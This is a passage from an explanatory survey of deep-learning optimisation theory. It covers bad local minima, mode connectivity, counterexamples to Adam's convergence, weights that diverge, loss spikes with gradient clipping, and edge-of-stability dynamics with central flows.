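Kawaguchi had shown that every local minimum of the squared error is global in linear networks of any depth. Sun and colleagues outline a simpler proof. The product R of all the weight matrices has rank at most p, the width of the narrowest layer. The problem of fitting the data directly with a matrix of rank at most p has no bad local minima, and the proof shows that every local minimum of the deep network has the same loss as some local minimum of this simpler problem. Under further conditions on the data and the layer widths, a stationary point is a global minimum if R has full rank and a saddle otherwise. In the two-neuron example, R is the number vw, which is 1 on the curve of minima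 and 0 at the saddle.

The main result for nonlinear networks applies when the last hidden layer has at least n neurons, where n is the number of training examples. That layer's outputs on the n examples form a matrix Z. If Z has rank n, some choice of output weights fits every example exactly. The loss is convex in the output weights, so it never rises along the straight line from the current output weights to the ones that fit. If Z has a lower rank, an arbitrarily small change to the earlier weights raises the rank to n for many activation functions. So from almost any point, there is a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises.

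Sun and colleagues state the conclusion as there being no bad basins. A bad basin is a bounded set of weights that contains no global minimum and has a strictly higher loss everywhere just outside it. The poor minimum of the two-valley function f at w = 0.960 is an example. A network with n neurons in its last hidden layer has no bad basins if the loss is convex in each prediction, the activation function is continuous and the inputs meet a mild condition. The guarantee fails with n − 1 neurons, because for any n distinct one-number inputs, there are targets and a one-hidden-layer network for which a strict bad local minimum exists.

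This requirement is much smaller than n²⁴, but the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained did not meet it either. Their fully connected networks had 512 neurons in the last hidden layer and were trained on 50,000 examples.

### Bad minima at any width

According to a classical theorem, if a network has one hidden layer with at least as many sigmoid neurons as training examples, every local minimum of the loss is global. Tian Ding, Dawei Li and Ruoyu Sun disproved this by showing that for any three or more distinct one-dimensional inputs, there are targets for which the loss has a local minimum that is not global, however wide the network.

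The error in the old proof also explains how bad local minima can exist without bad basins. The proof had shown that a downhill route to a global minimum exists from some point arbitrarily close to any given point, and wrongly concluded that there are no bad local minima. Sun and colleagues give a counterexample with a single neuron and the loss (1 − vφ(w))², where φ(z) = −(z − 1)²/8. At v = 1, w = 1 the loss is 1. Near this point v is positive and φ is never positive, so the loss is at least 1 and the point is a local minimum. But φ(1) = 0, so with w = 1 the loss is 1 for every v. One can therefore move to v = −1 without changing the loss, then increase w to 3.83, where the loss falls to 0. Because the loss never rises along this path, the local minimum does not lie in a bad basin.

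Gradient descent can get stuck even when the loss has no bad basins. In this example, gradient flow keeps v² − (w − 1)²/2 constant. From (v, w) = (1, 2), it reaches the plateau at v = 0.71 and stops with a loss of 1. From (1, 3), it passes below v = 0 and reaches zero loss. The starting points that end on the plateau fill a region of the plane, so a random start has a positive probability of getting stuck.

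Plateaus of this kind are common in ReLU networks. If every neuron outputs zero on every training example, small changes in the weights don't change the network's output, so the gradient is zero. These bad minima exist at any width, but a wide network with random starting weights rarely starts at one. With one training example and weights drawn independently from a symmetric distribution, each neuron outputs zero with probability ½, so all neurons in a 100-neuron network do so with probability about 10⁻³⁰.

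In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir gave a computer-assisted proof that bad local minima exist in a less contrived setting, for networks of 6 to 20 neurons. The inputs are Gaussian, and another network of the same form and size produces the targets, so F* = 0 and any remaining loss is optimisation error. In their experiments, gradient descent often ended in such minima, and more often as the networks grew. It did so much less often when the trained network had slightly more neurons than the one that produced the targets.

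Ding, Li and Sun's result extends to many smooth activation functions and to networks of any width and depth. It applies to generic inputs with d numbers each and suitably chosen targets, as long as d² + 3d/2 is less than n, the number of training examples. This condition excludes standard image tasks such as CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072. The theorem would need more than 9.4 million training images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

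The counterexamples are consistent with the convergence proofs. At a stationary point the gradient Σᵢ rᵢ∇f_θ(xᵢ) is zero. If K has full rank, the vectors ∇f_θ(xᵢ) are linearly independent, so every error rᵢ must be zero. A bad local minimum of the squared loss can therefore exist only where K does not have full rank. In the single-neuron example, K is zero along the whole plateau. The theorems for very wide networks show that training stays in a small region around the start where K has full rank, and they don't rule out bad minima elsewhere.

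### Low-loss paths between solutions

Two training runs that start from different random weights usually end at different solutions, with higher loss along the straight line between them. In 2018 two groups, led by Felix Draxler and Timur Garipov, independently found that a curved path of low loss usually connects the two solutions. This property is called mode connectivity.

Sun and colleagues describe the method that Garipov's group used. It fixes the two solutions θ₁ and θ₂ and joins them by a curve with one adjustable bend ψ:

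θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ψ + t²θ₂, for t between 0 and 1.

SGD then adjusts ψ to lower the average loss at random points on the curve. Draxler's group instead minimised the highest loss on the path. For a 164-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, three independently trained solutions seemed to lie in separate basins in the plane through them, but a curve of nearly constant loss joined two of them in a different plane.

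The two-neuron loss rises to 12.4 along the straight line between (4, ¼) and (¼, 4), but it never exceeds about 0.10 along a curve of the form above with its bend at (−0.125, −0.125).

Mode connectivity further weakens the inference that Im and colleagues drew from ridges between the end points of different optimisers, because such end points may lie in one connected valley. Daniel Freeman and Joan Bruna had proved a stronger property for very wide networks with one hidden ReLU layer, that the set of weights with a loss below any given level is connected. The "global minima" in the mode connectivity experiments are low-error solutions that SGD found, and a path between two of them does not rule out lower losses elsewhere.

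### A condition that allows bad minima

Most proofs of global convergence show either that training avoids bad minima or that there are none. *Broximal Alignment for Global Non-Convex Optimization* (Gruntkowska, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which an idealised method reaches a global minimum even when the loss has many bad minima. At each step, the method moves to the lowest point within a fixed distance of the current weights. The condition has two parts. First, away from the global minima, no step may overshoot a particular global minimum, meaning that the directions from the new point back to the old one and on to that minimum must form an angle of at least 90 degrees. Second, only a global minimum may be the unique lowest point within the fixed distance around it.

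Their example is |x| + 10 sin x, which has infinitely many local minima. From x = 20, gradient descent with small steps stops at the nearest one, x = 17.18. The idealised method with radius 2π moves to 17.18, 10.90 and 4.61, then reaches the global minimum at −1.47.

The theorem guarantees that repeatedly moving to the lowest point within a ball reaches the exact global minimum after a finite number of steps. It does not apply to gradient descent, and it does not bound the computation that each step takes. Gruntkowska and colleagues stress that finding the lowest point within a ball can be as hard as the original problem, and that any function satisfies the theorem's condition if the radius is large enough.

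## Divergence in Adam and losses without a minimum, 2018 to 2026

The convergence proofs for wide networks concern gradient descent and SGD, but people who train large models mostly use Adam or its variant AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In 2026 theorists were still publishing results on whether Adam converges.

### Adam's update

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for every weight. If g is the weight's gradient on the current batch and t is the step number, one step computes

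m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε), with m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ).

The recommended settings are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε only prevents division by zero.

Adam's average m covers roughly the last ten gradients, so noise from individual batches partly cancels. Its average v covers roughly the last thousand squared gradients, and dividing by the square root of v gives each weight its own step size. If every gradient were a thousand times larger, the steps would be the same. In the 20-layer chain that starts with all weights at 0.5, gradient descent needs 291,000 steps. Adam with the same η gets close to the solution in about 13 steps, but then overshoots.

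The corrections m̂ and v̂ matter early in training because both averages start at zero. After one step with the recommended settings, m = 0.1g and v = 0.001g², so m/√v would give a step of 3.2η, while the corrected ratio gives a step of η.

Two simpler methods are special cases of Adam. RMSProp sets β₁ = 0, so it takes its direction from the current gradient instead of a running average. Setting β₂ = 0 as well leaves only the sign of the gradient, so every step has length η.

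### A counterexample on a straight line

Kingma and Ba offered a proof that Adam converges for convex losses, meaning that its average regret goes to zero. Regret is the total loss over the steps minus the total that the best fixed weights would have had. The proof assumes, among other things, that step sizes shrink like 1/√t.

Adam's original convergence proof contains an error, which researchers at Google found in 2018 and explained in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019). The proof assumes that the effective step size, η/√v, never grows. This holds for SGD with shrinking steps and for AdaGrad, an older method whose denominator includes all past squared gradients. It can fail for Adam because v gives older gradients less and less weight, so v can shrink and the effective step size can grow.

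Their counterexample has one weight x, confined to the interval from −1 to 1. The loss is Cx at every third step and −x at the other two, with C above 2. Over three steps the losses add up to (C − 2)x, so the best point is −1. Reddi and colleagues set β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 for C = 3. Once v has settled into its cycle, the moves are as follows, in multiples of η:

| Gradient | √v | Move by SGD | Move by Adam | Move by AMSGrad |
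|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | −3 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.31 | +1 | +0.76 | +0.35 |
| −1 | 1.04 | +1 | +0.97 | +0.35 |
| Whole cycle | | −1 | +0.68 | −0.35 |

The large gradient enters v in the same step that it moves the weight, so the gradient is divided by nearly its own size. By the time the small gradients arrive, its contribution to v has mostly decayed, so each small gradient moves the weight almost as far as the large one did. Adam therefore drifts to +1, the worst point in the interval. Shrinking the steps like 1/√t does not prevent this, because the steps still add up to an unlimited distance.

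The weight and the loss both converge here, but the weight does not converge to a stationary point, because the average loss still slopes downwards from +1 into the interval.

AMSGrad, the fix that Reddi and colleagues proposed, divides by the square root of the largest v so far. In the example, the denominator stays at 2.86, so the small gradients are no longer divided by a smaller number than the large one, and x moves to −1. A larger β₂ also works in this case. With β₂ = 0.9, the three moves are −1.51, +0.52 and +0.54, and the direction of drift changes at about β₂ = 0.47.

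But Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, which covers the usual settings, a rarer and larger gradient can still keep Adam from converging to the minimum, even when the gradients come in random order. They ran Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99 on a gradient of 1,010 once in every 101 steps and −10 otherwise. Adam went to +1, while AMSGrad went to the minimum at −1. They suspected that Adam's failures on models with very many possible outputs have a similar cause, since a few batches there give large, informative gradients.

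Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that AMSGrad's original convergence proof was also flawed because it treated hyperparameters that change over time as if they were equal. They supplied a new proof. AMSGrad has not replaced Adam in practice.

*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) removed the remaining conditions. For every β₁ and β₂ below 1, repeating the slopes 2 + δ, −1 and −1 sends Adam to the wrong end of the interval if δ is small enough. These slopes never exceed 3 in size, whereas the earlier examples needed ever larger gradients as β₁ and β₂ approached 1. The theorem also has versions for AdamW and for Muon, a newer optimiser.

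Adam's regret in this example is small at realistic settings, however. With the recommended β₁ and β₂, the drift goes the wrong way only if δ is below about 0.00005. With β₂ = 0.95, which the developers of GPT-3 used, the limit is about 0.0027. The average regret is 2δ/3, so it is at most about 0.002 per step in the second case and far less in the first. An example with much higher regret at those settings still needs rare, large gradients.

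### Choosing the settings after the problem

In *RMSprop Converges with Proper Hyperparameter*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated a version of the counterexample in which the gradient is C once every C steps. For C = 10, RMSProp failed with β₂ below 0.955 and converged with β₂ above 0.956. Each problem they tried had such a threshold, which moved closer to 1 as C increased.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, which extends *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022), explain why this is compatible with the earlier theorem. Reddi and colleagues fix β₁ and β₂ and then choose a problem on which Adam fails to converge with those values, whereas practitioners choose β₁ and β₂ for a given problem. Similarly, for any fixed step size, gradient descent diverges on a steep enough quadratic, such as one with curvatures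 1 and 100 at η = 0.021, yet every quadratic has a step size at which it converges.

A large β₂ helps because v then changes slowly. If v were constant, RMSProp would be SGD with a fixed rescaling of each weight's gradient, and its average step would point downhill. But each batch's gradient changes the v used to rescale it, so the average step may not point downhill. Full gradients avoid this problem, and Shi and colleagues proved that RMSProp with full gradients and shrinking steps approaches stationary points for any β₂ between 0 and 1.

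Zhang and colleagues study Adam with batches. They assume β₁ < √β₂, a step size that shrinks like 1/√t, and a β₂ above a threshold that depends on the number of batches in one pass through the data. If every batch gradient is zero wherever the full gradient is, which is the overparameterised case, the smallest expected gradient norm seen so far falls to zero roughly like 1/√T. This is convergence in the second sense, to stationary points, and it does not bound the loss.

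The theorem requires a β₂ much closer to 1 than the values used in practice. When the batches are reshuffled in every pass, 1 − β₂ must be at most about n^(−5.5), where n is the number of batches. For 1,000 batches that is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, and double-precision arithmetic rounds such a β₂ to exactly 1. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the threshold is tight. In 2,500 runs on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found a low training loss for almost every β₁ when β₂ was large, and an error about 1.4 times higher in a region where both were small.

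They also proved that Adam with a small β₂ can diverge to infinity, which is worse than stopping at a bad point. Suppose there are three batches, with losses 1.5w², −0.5w² and −0.5w². Their average is w²/6, which has its minimum at zero. If β₁ = β₂ = 0, each step has length η. For positive w, one batch moves the weight towards zero and the other two move it away, so the weight grows by η in every pass. Even with steps that shrink like 1/√t, the weight, the gradient and the loss all go to infinity. However, two of these batch losses have no lower bound, whereas squared error and the logarithmic loss cannot go below zero.

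The theory suggests using a larger β₂ with smaller batches, because having more batches per pass raises the threshold for β₂. Zhang and colleagues collect experiments on language models that agree with this. For a model with 1.2 billion weights, the best β₂ was 0.999 with a batch size of 64, 0.99 with 512 and 0.95 with 2,048 or more. One rule of thumb replaces β₂ by β₂^(B₂/B₁) when the batch size changes from B₁ to B₂, so cutting the batch to an eighth would raise 0.95 to about 0.994. The experiments mostly measured performance on text outside the training set, so they do not isolate optimisation error. A larger β₂ is not always better, since some language models that trained well with 0.95 did worse with 0.999.

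### Steps that never shrink

The positive theorems let the step size go to zero. With a constant step size η, SGD is known to sometimes fail to converge. In the one-weight network with targets 1 and −1, the weight keeps jumping, although a histogram of its values over time settles down. The long-run excess loss is ½η/(2 − η), which is 0.026 for η = 0.1 and 0.0025 for η = 0.01.

Adam's steps shrink near a minimum, as Kingma and Ba expected, because the gradients averaged in m largely cancel while v stays the same. In the one-weight network, the gradients near the minimum are close to ±1, so √v is about 1, and m, their average with β₁ = 0.9, has a typical size of about 0.23. The steps therefore level off near 0.23η instead of shrinking to zero.

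Dereich, Graeber and Jentzen (2026), in *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods*, proved that if the squared step size divided by the batch size does not go to zero, the weights under Adam do not converge in mean square to any point, even a random one that differs from run to run. The proof covers a simple quadratic loss and deep networks with squared error, smooth activation functions and bounded data. Related theorems in the paper cover RMSProp and AMSGrad, so keeping the largest v, as AMSGrad does, does not prevent this. The loss can still hover close to its minimum even though the weights do not converge.

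The condition suggests either shrinking the steps or enlarging the batches. Zaheer, Reddi and colleagues had already shown in *Adaptive Methods for Nonconvex Optimization* that growing batches allow adaptive methods to converge. Developers of large models usually shrink the steps, but only partly. According to Heilman and Mohanty, both GPT-3 and Llama 2 finished training with a learning rate of 10 per cent of its peak. In the one-weight network, about a tenth of the leftover loss remains after such a cut.

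The theorem for deep networks requires the best achievable loss to be positive. Constant-step SGD has no gradient noise at weights that fit every example, but Adam can keep moving even there. On the noiseless loss ½w², with β₁ = β₂ = 0 and η = 0.1, a weight that starts at 0.05 jumps to −0.05 and back forever, because dividing by √v keeps the step the same size however small the gradient is. Dereich and colleagues cite a proof that such two-step cycles also exist for Adam on a quadratic when the corrections for early steps are left out. Heilman and Mohanty cite a noiseless example by Philippe Toint in which Adam with a fixed step size diverges on a smooth function of one variable, whatever the other settings.

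Even with shrinking steps, Adam can miss the minimum when the examples conflict. Suppose the one-weight network has three examples with targets 3, 0 and 0. The squared error is smallest at the mean, w = 1. If a method uses only the sign of each example's gradient, one example pushes w up and two push it down at any w between 0 and 3. With shrinking steps, w therefore settles at the median, w = 0, where the loss is 1.5, compared with 1 at the minimum. The weight converges, but the gradient of the full loss does not go to zero. Adam with β₂ between 0 and 1 has a smaller error of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam with a large enough β₂ reaches a neighbourhood of the stationary points, and that the size of this neighbourhood goes to zero as β₂ approaches 1. The error in the example arises because the targets are asymmetric. According to a 2025 theorem that Heilman and Mohanty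 describe, Adam finds the true minimum on a class of strongly convex quadratic problems if and only if the data distribution is symmetric.

### Weights that run to infinity

In all of these cases the optimiser causes the failure. Weights can also fail to converge because the loss has no minimum, and then they grow without bound even under exact gradient descent with tiny steps.

The most common case is classification with the logarithmic loss, or cross-entropy. Suppose a model has a single weight w and two training examples, x = 1 in class A and x = −1 in class B. Any positive w classifies both correctly. The loss is log(1 + e^(−w)), which falls towards zero as w grows but never reaches it. The gradient shrinks along with the loss, so w grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps. Starting from w = 0 with learning rate η = 1, w is about 6.9 and the loss about 0.001 after a thousand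 steps. After a million steps, w is about 13.8 and the loss about 0.000001.

The same thing happens whenever a network's last layer can separate the classes, because multiplying that layer's weights by a constant above 1 makes every correct answer more confident. The loss converges to F* and the gradient goes to zero, so the first two senses of convergence hold and only the third fails. There is no global error, and the divergence doesn't harm the loss. A penalty on large weights gives the problem a minimum. In the example, adding 0.0005w² puts the minimum at w ≈ 5.2.

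Squared error can lack a minimum too. *Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods* (Gallon, Jentzen and Lindner, 2022) studies networks with one input and one hidden layer of at least two neurons. In its main example, the target is a step function that is 0 on the left half of an interval and 1 on the right half, and the loss is the squared error integrated over the interval. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't equal the step. But two ReLU neurons can make a ramp of slope k that rises from 0 to 1 across the jump, with an error of 1/(12k). Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 requires increasing the slope from about 8 to about 830. The loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite weights make it exactly zero.

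Gallon and colleagues show that this loss is at least some fixed ε > 0 at every stationary point, and that gradient flow converges to a stationary point unless its weights go to infinity. The loss never rises under gradient flow, so a run that starts with a loss below ε can't converge to a stationary point, and its weights must go to infinity. The theorem does not guarantee that the loss then falls to zero.

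With smooth activation functions such as the logistic function, no best network exists for some targets without jumps, including some polynomials. One reason is that two neurons can combine into (σ(x + h) − σ(x))/h, which approaches the derivative σ′(x) as h shrinks. The output weights ±1/h then grow without limit, and two neurons may be unable to represent the derivative exactly. For these polynomial targets, Gallon and colleagues prove that the weights go to infinity in any run whose loss approaches the greatest lower bound. The result covers both gradient flow and gradient descent with ordinary steps.

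These networks are tiny and the data continuous, but the paper also gives a case with only three data points and no global minimum. In a proof, one therefore cannot always assume both that the weights stay bounded, as Sun suggested, and that the run approaches F*.

### Loss spikes and gradient clipping

In large training runs, divergence usually looks like a spike, in which the loss jumps within a few steps and then either recovers or keeps rising. Meta researchers reported in 2022 that the loss sometimes diverged while they were training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. They recovered by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier saved copy of the model.

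One way Adam can produce sudden movements starts with a weight whose gradient has been close to zero for a long time. Its v is tiny, so a new gradient is divided by a very small number. Kingma and Ba give the largest possible step in this situation as η(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), which is 3.2η with their settings, but this covers only the first step. If the new gradient persists, m grows faster than √v, and the twelfth step is about 6.6η long. With β₂ = 0.95, no step in the same sequence is longer than about 1.1η. A large β₂ protects Adam against the counterexamples to its convergence, but it also makes the method slower to adjust when gradients grow.

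A single bad batch can also make Adam move weights in the wrong direction. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time, is −100 for one batch, and then returns to 1. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, Adam's average gradient m drops to −9.1 and stays negative for 22 steps, during which the weight moves about 3.6η in the wrong direction. If this happens to many weights at once, the loss can rise sharply.

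Gradient clipping limits the second effect. When the length of the full gradient exceeds a threshold c, clipping rescales the gradient to length c. According to Heilman and Mohanty, GPT-3 and Llama 2 both used a threshold of 1. In the one-weight example, clipping changes the bad gradient to −1, so m falls only to 0.8 and the weight never reverses direction. Clipping does little to limit the first effect, because Adam's steps barely depend on the scale of the gradient.

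For plain gradient descent, clipping limits the length of the step directly. On the two-valley function f, gradient descent with η = 0.05 jumped from w = 10 to −188 and then diverged. With a clipping threshold of 1, no step is longer than 0.05, and the weight moves down from 10 and converges to the poor minimum at w = 0.960 in about 180 steps. Clipping therefore prevents the divergence but does not reduce the global error of 0.60.

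A relaxed smoothness condition explains why this works. The descent lemma needs a constant L that limits the curvature everywhere. Qi (2026), in *Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality*, notes that for deep networks L often does not exist, or is so large that the step size it recommends is close to zero. The relaxed condition, called (L₀, L₁)-smoothness, lets the curvature grow with the gradient:

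‖∇²F(θ)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇F(θ)‖.

The left side is the size of the largest curvature, positive or negative. No single L works for f, but f satisfies this condition with L₀ = 21 and L₁ = 1. Where the gradient is large, a safe step size is roughly 1/(L₀ + L₁‖∇F‖), so each step moves at most about 1/L₁ however steep the slope. Clipping imposes the same kind of limit. Where the gradient is small, the step size can stay large. Descending safely from w = 10 with one fixed step size would require η of about 1/1,196. Near the minimum, reducing the remaining distance a hundredfold would then take about 780 steps, compared with 11 steps using η = 0.05 and clipping.

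*Convergence Guarantees for RMSProp and Adam in Generalized-smooth Non-convex Optimization* (2024) extends this to adaptive methods, proving that RMSProp and Adam converge with suitable settings when a version of the condition holds for each weight separately. The proof allows the gradient noise to grow with the gradient, whereas Ghadimi and Lan's analysis of SGD needs a fixed limit σ² on the noise. Zhang and colleagues point out that even linear regression can violate such a limit.

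None of these theorems predicts when a particular large run will spike. Recent work studies the question on simpler functions. Heilman and Mohanty describe a 2026 paper in which Bai and colleagues ran Adam with different settings on polynomials that are extremely flat around their minimum. Some settings led to stable convergence, some to spikes, and others to a steady oscillation like that of the sign-only method.

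## Training that improves without settling, 2021 to 2026

Most guarantees for gradient descent assume that each step is small relative to the curvature of the loss. From 2018, several groups noticed signs that neural-network training breaks this assumption. In 2021 a systematic study showed that training breaks it at almost any practical step size, and that the loss still keeps falling.

### Sharpness rises to 2/η and stays there

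Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step, so sampling noise could not explain their results. They tracked the sharpness during training. On a quadratic, gradient descent with step size η converges only if the sharpness is below 2/η.

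Cohen and colleagues' main test network had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a tiny step size, η = 2/600, the sharpness dipped briefly and then rose until the network classified 99 per cent of the images correctly, but the sharpness never reached 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

With η = 0.01 the threshold 2/η is 200, and the sharpness reached it partway through training. The weights began to jump back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, a little further each time. The jumps were at first too small to affect the loss, but about 215 steps later they made it spike. On a quadratic they would have grown forever, but in the network the loss came back down and kept falling over the long run, though it often rose from one step to the next. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200 for the rest of training. Cohen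 and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

The sharpness levelled off near 2/η for each of the larger step sizes η tested. In one run, cutting the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000 made the sharpness start rising again immediately. It stopped near 300, so the larger step size had been holding it down.

They found the same pattern, with some exceptions, in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, each trained with two loss functions, in a Transformer (the architecture behind language models) trained on text, and in a deep linear network. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training, as the network becomes confident about its answers. Wider networks sharpen less, which fits the theory of infinitely wide networks, where the curvature hardly changes.

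Gradient descent can avoid the edge of stability, but this takes many more steps. Cohen and colleagues followed gradient flow for a VGG image network trained on all of CIFAR-10, and the sharpness climbed from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the threshold throughout, gradient descent would need a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, it reached 99 per cent accuracy in 329 steps. The threshold at that step size is 12.5, so this run went through a region with less than a hundredth of the peak curvature on the gradient flow path.

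### Why the descent lemma gives no guarantee

For a general step size, the descent lemma reads

F(θₜ₊₁) ≤ F(θₜ) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇F(θₜ)‖².

The bracket, 1 − ηL/2, is positive only if L is below 2/η. With η = 0.1 and L = 21, it is −0.05, so the lemma guarantees only that the loss rises by no more than 0.005‖∇F‖² in one step. Restricting L to the curvature along the training path does not help, because that curvature is also at or above 2/η.

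Weaker assumptions do not always make a theorem apply at the edge of stability, where the loss does not fall at every step. Cohen and colleagues point out that one proof under the relaxed smoothness condition, which lets curvature grow with the gradient, still implies that the loss falls at every step. The wide-network theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues has the same implication.

The lemma also suggests measuring the sharpness regularly and setting the step size η to one divided by it. When Cohen and colleagues tried this, the loss fell at every step, but the method did much worse than a fixed step size of one divided by the initial sharpness, even though the fixed step size often made the loss go up.

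### A two-variable example

The following loss shows how the sharpness can regulate itself:

F(x, y) = ½yx² + ½(22 − y)².

The curvature in the x direction is y, which is almost exactly the sharpness while x is small. For positive y, the loss reaches its minimum of zero at x = 0, y = 22. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηy and adds η(22 − y − ½x²) to y.

With η = 0.05 the threshold is 40, and a run from x = 1, y = 15 converges to the minimum. With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20, which is less than the curvature at the minimum, and the same start gives this run:

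| Step | y | Size of x | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 1.00 | 32 |
| 12 | 20.0 | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 21.5 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 37 | 21.8 | 0.71 | 5.5 |
| 49 | 20.0 | 3.41 | 118 |
| 54 | 18.8 | 2.44 | 61 |
| 64 | 20.1 | 1.18 | 16 |
| Long run | 20 | 2 | 42 |

For the first 12 steps x shrinks, and y rises because a larger y lowers the loss. This rise in y is progressive sharpening. Once y passes 20, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. At first y keeps rising, because ½x² is negligible. By step 37, ½x² is larger than 22 − y, so y starts to fall. The loss spikes at step 49, y drops below 20, and the jumps in x shrink. The cycle then repeats, with a second spike of about 65, and each swing is smaller than the last.

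The weights end up alternating forever between (2, 20) and (−2, 20). At both points, each step multiplies x by exactly −1, and the two terms in the update to y cancel.

y decreases because of the derivative of ½yx² with respect to y. Since ½yx² is cubic, a quadratic approximation of the loss around a point on the line x = 0 leaves out its effect on y and predicts that x will grow without limit.

The loss ends up above its starting value here because, with two variables, the only way to make progress raises the curvature. A network has many other directions in which the loss can fall while the sharpness stays the same. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, gives a three-variable example in which gradient descent reaches the boundary of the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η, then moves along that boundary while the loss along the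 valley floor keeps falling.

### Self-stabilisation

The same thing happens for a general loss. Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee worked out the mechanism, which they call self-stabilisation, in a paper published in 2023. Let θ̄ be the midpoint of the jumps, u the sharpest direction, a the current displacement along it, and s(θ) the sharpness. Expanding the loss to third order gives the gradient at the displaced point:

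∇F(θ̄ + au) ≈ ∇F(θ̄) + a·s(θ̄)·u + ½a²∇s(θ̄).

The middle term changes sign with a and produces the jumping. The last term depends on a², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Each step also moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the sharpness, as if gradient descent were minimising the sharpness with step size ½ηa². In the example, ∇s is (0, 1), and the last term is the ½x² that reduces y.

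The effect grows with the square of the displacement, so it is negligible while the jumps are small and becomes strong once they are large. This explains why the sharpness falls so abruptly after a loss spike, but why it rises in the first place was still an open question in 2026.

### The central flow

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, gave up on predicting individual jumps and averaged over them. The displacement a averages to zero, so the middle term of the expansion disappears. Writing σ² for the average of a², the midpoint then follows

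dθ/dt = −η[∇F(θ) + ½σ²∇s(θ)],

with one unit of time per step. While the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero and the equation is ordinary gradient flow. When the sharpness reaches 2/η and would rise further, only one value of σ² keeps it there:

σ² = −2 ∇s·∇F / ‖∇s‖².

In the two-variable example at (0, 20), ∇s is (0, 1) and ∇F is (0, −2), so σ² = 4. The flow therefore predicts jumps of size 2, which is the size the run settles into. It also predicts that the average loss is the loss at the midpoint plus σ²/η, here 2 + 40 = 42, which is also exact.

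The central flow is gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η, for step size η. At the boundary, it removes the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness and follows the rest. Cohen and colleagues proved that the loss along the central flow never increases, and that it falls no faster than under gradient flow from the same weights. A larger step size moves the weights faster but confines them to a smaller region.

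Often several eigenvalues of the Hessian reach 2/η. A matrix then replaces the single number σ² and describes how far the weights jump in each sharp direction. Three conditions determine this matrix: no Hessian eigenvalue may rise above 2/η, the weights may jump only in directions whose eigenvalue equals 2/η, and the matrix must be a valid covariance matrix, so no direction has a negative variance.

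Cohen and colleagues' main example is a Vision Transformer, a Transformer that classifies images, trained on part of CIFAR-10 with squared error and step size η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 around step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue reached the same value around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights throughout, while gradient flow steadily drifted away from them. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the variance of the jumps in each direction, although the individual jumps looked erratic. Cohen and colleagues report similar results on other architectures. The predictions get worse with larger step sizes and after large spikes. Errors from spikes and from terms beyond the third order are more common with cross-entropy than with squared error.

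### Rivals and a derivation, 2026

Cohen and colleagues derived the central flow by informal averaging and justified it by its accuracy. Berthier found a setting in which it is a limit of gradient descent. He writes the loss as g + εh, where g is a valley with a flat floor, h is a gentle slope along the floor, and ε is small. Gradient descent then moves on three timescales. The weights jump across the valley at every step, the cycles of self-stabilisation take on the order of 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the floor takes on the order of 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, the last two are about 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε goes to zero, the path approaches gradient flow on h, restricted to the part of the floor where the sharpness is at most 2/η.

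The derivation matches terms of each size but does not bound the terms it leaves out, so Berthier describes his results as "conjectures with strong supporting evidence." It also assumes that the limiting path stays in the stable region, which he shows can fail. If nothing disturbs the weights across the valley, the jumps shrink to almost nothing before the sharpness reaches 2/η. The weights then travel far past the boundary before the jumps grow large enough to affect their path, and in his example the run diverges. The two-variable loss can fail for the same reason. From y = 10 with η = 0.1, the first step sets x to exactly zero, and y climbs to the unstable minimum at 22 and stays there. Berthier conjectures that the central flow needs some small disturbance, such as noise or rounding error.

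His analysis also explains a pattern in real networks. While only one eigenvalue is at the threshold, the fluctuations in sharpness die down, as in the table above. When a second eigenvalue reaches the threshold, the fluctuations grow and persist. With two sharp directions, usually no fixed pattern of jumps balances the pull in both, so the direction of jumping has to keep changing.

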